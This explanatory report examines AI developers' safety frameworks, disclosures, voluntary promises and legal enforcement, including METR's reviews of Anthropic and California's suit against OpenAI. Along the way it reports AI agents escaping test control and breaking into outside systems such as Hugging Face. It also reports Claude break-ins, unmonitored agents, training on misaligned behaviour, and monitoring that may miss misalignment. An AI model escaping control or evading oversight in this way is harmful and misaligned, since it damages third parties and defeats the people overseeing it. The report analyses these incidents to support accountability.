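In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). For each company and criterion, they published a score, the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagreed with its grade could identify which judgments to dispute.

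Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. Suppose one company scored 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 20% and 60%. The peer ceiling would be 70%, although neither company scored above 45% overall. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%.

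| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The worst result for unforeseen harms is within the third row, where most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. Their frameworks concentrate on set categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't describe a process for noticing other risks. An outsider worried about a new kind of harm couldn't learn from most of the twelve documents whether the company was looking for it.

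Readers would also struggle to predict what a company would do about a danger it did find. No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" with no way to measure them, and most frameworks qualify big decisions, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if all their models became more dangerous together, it's possible that none would have to act. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

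These grades measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A careless company could outscore a careful one by writing a fuller framework, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark also came partly from SaferAI's own earlier work. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field, and the companies wrote these frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because it counts only practices that at least one AI company had already put in writing.

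The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the 2024 figures on how little developers published about risks, covers more than safety. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. It fell partly because the 2025 index changed many of its questions, which made high scores harder to get, and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything the index covers, but IBM isn't competing to build the most capable models, where secrets are more valuable.

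### What METR found behind the published reports

The best evidence on what public reports leave out comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to unpublished material.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of one of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied largely on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not support it. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, changed its mind. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which matters more than usual because each person was 6% of the sample.

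In March, METR (2026) reviewed a version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model that included five passages missing from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring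 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A member of the public could therefore have learned the right risk rating but been wrong about the reason for it. Working safeguards may keep the risk low when a better model arrives, but a risk that is low because the model can't do much harm may rise with the next release.

This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but not confirm the facts behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions.

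*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. In a separate assessment that ended that month, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was now improving its models. For this, METR saw internal training data and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. If AI speeds up the building of better AI, outsiders have less time to notice a new danger before the next model arrives.

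The public August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement could be accurate and still leave readers thinking that the speed-up was well below two.

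Even with unpublished evidence, the METR team remained uncertain how much faster Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks. Most of the team concluded that the pace had about doubled, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast as before. In the main analysis, benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A company that published only one of these estimates, without the method, could make its progress look barely faster than before or almost three times as fast.

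Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private evidence, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven

Even a simple count of incidents can mislead outsiders. California's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI alleged that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

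Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) includes no response from OpenAI to these figures. It cites the company's August report on the Hugging Face attack and its statement that it was building more isolated test environments, further restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

The allegation is serious, but no court has ruled on it, and the two numbers could differ for reasons other than concealment. If fifty agents escape through the same hole during one test, a company could count one incident or fifty. OpenAI may also have found more incidents after publishing the lower number. Outsiders could settle this quickly if they had both lists of incidents, with dates and a definition of "incident". Without the lists, they have to trust either the company or the attorney general.

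Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by Claude and found three. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The count it gave in July was wrong, though there was no sign of dishonesty, and readers could judge that count only because the company had said how it searched.

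Disclosures can also be unclear because companies use the same words to mean different things. Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July attack did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the attackers accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI presumably meant its own customers. Someone who had read only OpenAI's statement would have had no reason to suspect that the attackers had accessed any company's customer data.

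### What companies leave out or decide for themselves

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for assessing the speed-up in the company's AI R&D. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the information was commercially sensitive.

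His reason deserves some weight even from people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. A report on how to speed up AI research could itself speed up that research, which is the danger it was meant to assess. A detailed account of a security flaw may help a thief. But the company decides what counts as a secret, and the facts most useful for judging risk are often the ones a competitor would pay for.

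METR negotiated a partial remedy. It could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know where information is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgment about that information, but this is better than relying on the company's assessment of itself.

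Developers also make choices in their tests that readers can easily mistake for technical facts. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra sometimes refuses dangerous tasks during ability tests, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes because it would rather overestimate the model's abilities than miss one.

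That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but it makes results hard to compare across companies. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 25 and refuses 35. Its reported success rate would be 75% if the company counted refusals as successes, 40% if it counted them as failures, and 62% if it left them out. A customer comparing system cards that used these three methods might think they described very different models.

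The same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied mainly on the model's alignment as the safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle such choices, because they depend on what people consider safe enough. She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers have to make these judgments, and that each developer explain its choice at each point. Developers would still make the choices themselves, but it would be harder to leave one unexplained, and the Office could compare their answers.

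### Readers with skill, and readers with power

A good disclosure also needs a reader who can use it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a government body can make use of safety reports only if it can keep them secure, understand them and act on them, and is independent enough to act impartially. They warn that meeting these conditions will take governments a lot of time and talent.

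Few readers of a safety disclosure have everything they need to evaluate and act on it. METR has the skill to find a miscounted survey answer but no power to stop a release. A member of Congress shares that power but probably won't read 186 pages about misalignment. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It is probably the best placed of the three, but Martino Lena points out that it still has to work largely with definitions the developers chose.

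Kolt and colleagues would share different information with different groups. Governments would get commercially sensitive details about models in training, while outside experts and other developers would get information about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. This arrangement would reduce developers' fear of helping competitors, but ordinary people would have to rely on the experts and officials who had access.

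### When disclosure has worked

Outsiders have still learned important things from published reports. Most coverage of Anthropic's August report led with its rating for misalignment, which had risen from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed to a disclosure in a later chapter that it considered more serious. For eleven months, Anthropic had not screened its contractors' conversations with its models using the filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

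In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz highlights Anthropic's disclosures that, in one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored, and that a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. He finds several of the disclosed facts alarming, and notes that Anthropic did not have to reveal them.

These cases show that disclosure can inform people, but it is harder to show that it makes anyone safer. The gap in the filters ended in April 2026, four months before Anthropic published the report, so the publicity cannot have closed it. There is better evidence that outside scrutiny changes what companies know and publish. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing transcripts for METR. After criticizing the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Developers have also responded to grades.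 Much of the 2024 rise in the Transparency Index came from companies giving the researchers previously unpublished information, although the fall a year later suggests that the effect may not last.

Researchers at AI companies also study competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies train or monitor their models, according to Cotra, who often talks to such researchers. Companies find it hard to share these details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn from one another mainly through published reports. But she says the reports usually lack the practical detail that would make them most useful. Her evidence is anecdotal, though she is well placed to gather it.

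Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use safety frameworks to judge a company's exposure to AI risks, though this is mostly a prediction. Investors now have more reason to try, because Anthropic had filed its prospectus with the US securities regulator by late October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). But shareholders mainly want to know about risks to the share price, which include lawsuits and bans but not most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

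Voluntary disclosure can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic got the best score for its framework and published the long report, which its critics then drew on for months. A competitor that ran its contractors' chats without filters and said nothing would have avoided the headline. If outsiders see little of what developers do and punish what they see, a company protects its reputation best by publishing less, unless every developer has to answer the same questions.

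## Are voluntary commitments kept?

Keeping a safety promise can cost a developer sales, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. A developer may therefore break a promise it made sincerely.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model that would earn $10 billion. Safety work would cost each of them $2 billion, mostly through delay. If only one skips it, that company releases first and takes $3 billion of the other's sales. But skipping the work also makes a serious accident more likely, and the backlash would hit the whole industry. Each company that skips it therefore costs both of them an expected $4 billion.

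| Profits in billions of dollars (Alder, Birch) | Birch does the work | Birch skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Alder does the work | 8, 8 | 1, 9 |
| Alder skips it | 9, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would rather they both did the work, and made $8 billion each, than both skipped it and made $2 billion each. But if Birch does the work, Alder can make $9 billion by skipping it (10 + 3 − 4). If Birch skips it, Alder makes $2 billion by skipping it too, and only $1 billion by doing it (10 − 2 − 3 − 4). Each company therefore makes $1 billion more by skipping the work, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to do the work doesn't change the payoffs in the table unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

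Concern for its reputation can give a company a financial reason to keep a voluntary commitment. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company more than $600 million but less than $1.5 billion, and getting caught breaking it would cost $3 billion as customers and staff left. If the company had a one in five chance of getting caught, its expected loss would be $600 million, so it would still save money by breaking the promise. If outside auditors raised the chance to one in two, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, and keeping the promise would cost less than breaking it.

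Alder and Birch may also compete again over later models, and each could keep its promise only as long as the other does. A company caught skipping would then gain $1 billion now but lose $6 billion in every later round. If each round has an even chance of leading to another, the companies can expect one more round on average. Even a one in four chance of getting caught would then deter them, because the expected loss of $1.5 billion would exceed the $1 billion gain.

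These figures make cooperation look fairly easy, but they apply only if the future resembles the present. A company that expects its next model to win the market permanently has no future cooperation to lose by breaking its promise. A third developer that never promised anything is also a problem, because Alder and Birch can punish it only by skipping their own safety work. And the table includes only the companies' losses from an accident, which may be a small part of the total.

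### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had kept the promises they made to President Biden. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find flaws, and looked for answers in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

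The sixteen companies scored an average of 53% on keeping their voluntary commitments. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only in July 2024. Every company had reported what its main model could do, which also helps to market the model. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

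A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company has good reason to say little about how it guards its model weights. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got the top score for marking AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

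The scores also can't show how much the promises changed, because many of these companies would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it and whether they would have done it without the commitment. These reports would take little effort and would give later researchers something to compare.

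The Seoul promise of 2024 is easier to check, because each company promised to publish a document. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the full definitions of severe risk were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. Twenty companies have now signed, according to CSIS, but Stelling and colleagues found only twelve published frameworks to grade, so at most 60% of the signatories can have met the deadline. The exact figure depends on what counts as a framework. For example, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Samsung published one only for AI that runs on its devices.

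France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai, were among the first sixteen companies to sign (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* still recorded no published framework for Z.ai and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

For this index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute's summary also gives the grades from December 2025.

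| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

These grades measure safety practices in general, so a company can get an F without having broken a promise. They are also the opinions of a small panel, chosen by an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The panel provided better, more specific evidence when it concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the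 voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

The institute also found that the same four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The law may therefore have caused some of the improvement in voluntary documents.

### Two disputed promises

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It described the release as experimental and planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. It published a short report about three weeks after the release. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

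The critics have the better argument, because the public was already using the model, and a safety report is most useful to people before they start using it. But no signatory had promised to treat experimental releases the same as other releases, so Google could make its case without contradicting anything it had signed.

The second dispute is over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done so the month before, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganised team might do as much work as before or much less. Readers can't tell which from the two accounts, but an auditor could probably find out in a day by asking who carried out the latest risk assessments.

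### How developers have rewritten their promises

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment". Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

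Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. But Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. It had also warned that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, in which case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The change was therefore within Anthropic's own rules. Most people had still understood the policy as a promise to stop, and Anthropic benefited from that interpretation for more than two years.

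Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem", much like the one facing Alder and Birch. If a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic promises to match their precautions. If even one cannot, and Anthropic has no clear lead, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

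This is close to the strategy that lets Alder and Birch cooperate, in which each keeps its promise as long as the other does. The strategy depends on knowing what the other company is doing, and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Before relaxing its requirements in response to a rival, OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible,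 but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

An earlier OpenAI promise was more valuable for unforeseen harms. Stelling and colleagues point out that the first version of OpenAI's framework set up a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk, because its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". They found nothing comparable in the later frameworks they graded.

They also compared earlier and later frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, it said only that it "may" notify them, and it no longer promised outside testing. Google DeepMind's older framework set a danger threshold at AI that could, for instance, double the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. In September 2025, the company changed this to "substantially accelerating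 from historical rates", a threshold that is much harder to show a model has reached. It also began to let staff justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

Some revisions made the promises stronger. Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced regular risk reports and outside review of them. In April, the company let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, approve the choice of outside reviewers. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Most of these changes oblige a company to examine more risks or explain itself better. The promises that companies weakened were more often promises to stop, which cost far more to keep.

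OpenAI's Astra model is the best example of a demanding commitment that affected what a company did. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that ignored its own framework would not have accepted that much extra computing. But OpenAI made this decision weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while regulators and journalists were watching closely and it was rewriting the framework.

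### What a promise lacks

The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments and no penalty for breaking them. The commitments also outlasted the administration that collected them, so it is unclear to whom the companies now answer. The September 2026 accord is backed by an official task force, but the task force has announced no penalties either.

Vague wording would make the commitments hard to enforce. The companies' 2023 promises included "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to devise a test for this before they could score it. The July 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could say it had promised nothing about its current products. The White House fixed this for the companies that signed in September by setting the threshold at each company's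 own best model.

Companies also assess their own compliance and can change the rules afterwards. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and not designed one set to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy allowed six months between tests instead of three. The change was reasonable, since rushing makes tests worse, and few companies publish such a list. But a company that can relax its rules after breaking them can achieve compliance without changing its behaviour.

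When the law makes some of a developer's safety promises binding, the others may remain voluntary. In 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and Europe, separate from its main safety framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Breaking one of those extra promises may therefore not breach the document the law requires. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy.

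Finally, voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and neither has published a safety framework. Competitor clauses make this worse, because one careless company with a sufficiently capable model can free several others from their promises.

OpenAI now wants developers to adopt common rules. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies should put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November, the company proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before making their models more capable than an agreed limit. This would solve Alder and Birch's problem if all the leading developers joined and somebody checked.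 But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass the check.

### Partial substitutes for a safety law

Even without a law on AI safety, a company can face legal action for misleading people about its promises. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that mislead consumers about something that affects their choices, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could treat broken promises in a safety framework the same way. States have similar laws, and California is using its own against OpenAI.

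These laws work best against false statements about the present. A company acts deceptively if it says it tests every model for hacking ability when it doesn't, but probably not if it openly announces that it will stop testing next month. The commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking the order that follows. As under SB 53, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

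Under securities law, investors can sue a company that knowingly misleads them about something important if the share price falls when the truth comes out. Anthropic has filed a prospectus to sell shares, so its claims about safety now carry a legal risk that they did not carry in 2023. But American courts often dismiss cases about vague optimism. A statement such as "we take safety seriously" will rarely support a lawsuit, whereas a specific claim such as "we monitor every training run" might. Any damages go to the shareholders, not to the people an unsafe model has hurt.

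Insurers have money at stake and can check a company's safety promises before anything goes wrong. They can make cover depend on inspections, and may be able to refuse a claim if the company misdescribed its safety practices when it applied. However, an insurer that has agreed to pay at most $500 million has little reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

A large customer can do more because it can turn a promise into a contract. A national health service could require a developer to follow the framework in force at signing, admit auditors, and ask permission before weakening any safeguard. It could cancel the contract if the developer broke these terms. For Alder, skipping the safety work is worth $1 billion. If a government contract would bring it $2 billion in profit and auditors would catch a breach 60% of the time, skipping would cost it an expected $1.2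 billion, so it would do the work. With a contract worth half as much, the expected loss would be $600 million, which would not be enough to deter it.

Governments that buy AI models may want developers to loosen their restrictions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually reversed those bans and sought defence partnerships.

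## Does making the duties binding solve the enforcement problem?

A binding law lets officials punish a developer for breaking its safety promises. Nobody can do that under the Seoul commitments or the White House accord. But someone still has to notice the breach, prove it in court, and win a penalty large enough to change the developer's behaviour. SB 53 has applied to large developers since 1 January 2026. By early December, California had announced no penalty under it, although a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it with four releases.

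### The first accusations under SB 53

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law in February, days after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had added these safeguards before the release.

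OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the safety report it published with the model, the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber risk also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

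Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

A judge could decide what the framework meant by reading it, but would find it much harder to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, because even OpenAI lacks a reliable test. The state would normally have to prove its case, so the lack of a test would help OpenAI. If the framework had instead required OpenAI to show that a model lacked this ability before leaving out the safeguards, the same uncertainty would have counted against the company.

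The second accusation, in September, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model would get a risk tier from one to three in every category, which would determine its safeguards. The Midas Project found no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

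OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its safety work and that the newer document described how that work met legal requirements. It had used the older framework to rate Astra "critical" for hacking. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

This accusation is stronger than the one in February because it depends much less on interpretation. Anyone can search a system card for a tier. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the Midas Project says the company had promised to publish its assessments. For hacking, the missing tier may have made little practical difference, since OpenAI had already given Astra its highest rating. The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to excuse for a model released within two months of the Hugging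 Face attack.

The Midas Project found both problems by reading what OpenAI had published, which is some evidence that disclosure helps outsiders catch a company breaking its own rules. But only the state attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and in February his office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, the public still doesn't know whether the state thinks OpenAI broke the law.

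### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. Meanwhile, the company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases containing health information. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

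The suit has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, and the state does not have to show that anyone lost money by believing them. The second is public nuisance, which usually covers things that interfere with a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. Bonta claims that OpenAI's practices are a nuisance because they could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

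The nuisance claim is the riskier of the two. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. California's courts have been more receptive. Paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint in homes after losing a nuisance case there. OpenAI was not selling the research models that attacked Hugging Face, so it is more like a factory with a leaking tank, which may help the state. But the attack directly harmed one company, and the state will have to show that it posed a real danger to everyone else.

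Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties, and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

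Other companies' models have broken into outside systems. That is a reason to investigate those companies too, or to write common rules, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

The complaint's title page cites only the two older laws, although SB 53 had been in force for more than six months at the time of the attack. SB 53 probably fits the attack badly. Its ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, which the law firm O'Melveny describes as a "narrow set" of risks. Even OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to training and evaluation, according to Goryachev's *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (2026). The older laws also give a court more remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests.

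SB 53 has not necessarily failed. Prosecutors tend to prefer laws that courts have already interpreted many times, and SB 53 could still matter to the case because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the choice of older laws is awkward for people who think new AI statutes are the best way to deal with new AI harms. California's nuisance law, which dates from 1872, can apply to AI agents because it concerns effects on the public and does not list the possible causes, though engineers could not learn from it how to run a safe test.

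At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Boone reports that they accuse the chatbot of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and feigning compassion towards vulnerable users. SB 53's single-incident test excludes these harms.

Four days before California sued, a group of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026), a much larger demand than California's. Like California, they rely on the state's law against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). Private organisations suing under this law generally have to show that they have lost money or property,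 which is difficult when the catastrophe they fear has not happened. A judge may also be reluctant to order a halt that no legislature has voted for.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

A penalty deters a company if

p × F > S

where p is the chance that the company will have to pay, F is the size of the penalty, and S is what the company saves by breaking the rule. The value of p is lower than the chance of getting caught, because the state must also decide to sue and then win. Suppose outsiders notice 80% of missing risk assessments, the attorney general sues over 30% of those, and he wins 60% of his cases. Then p is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 14.4%.

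The maximum penalties differ greatly. The last column of the table shows the maximum under each law for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue that breaks the law four times.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Total for four violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | $4 million |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $10 million |
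| RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | $10 million for the first violation, $30 million for each later one | $100 million |
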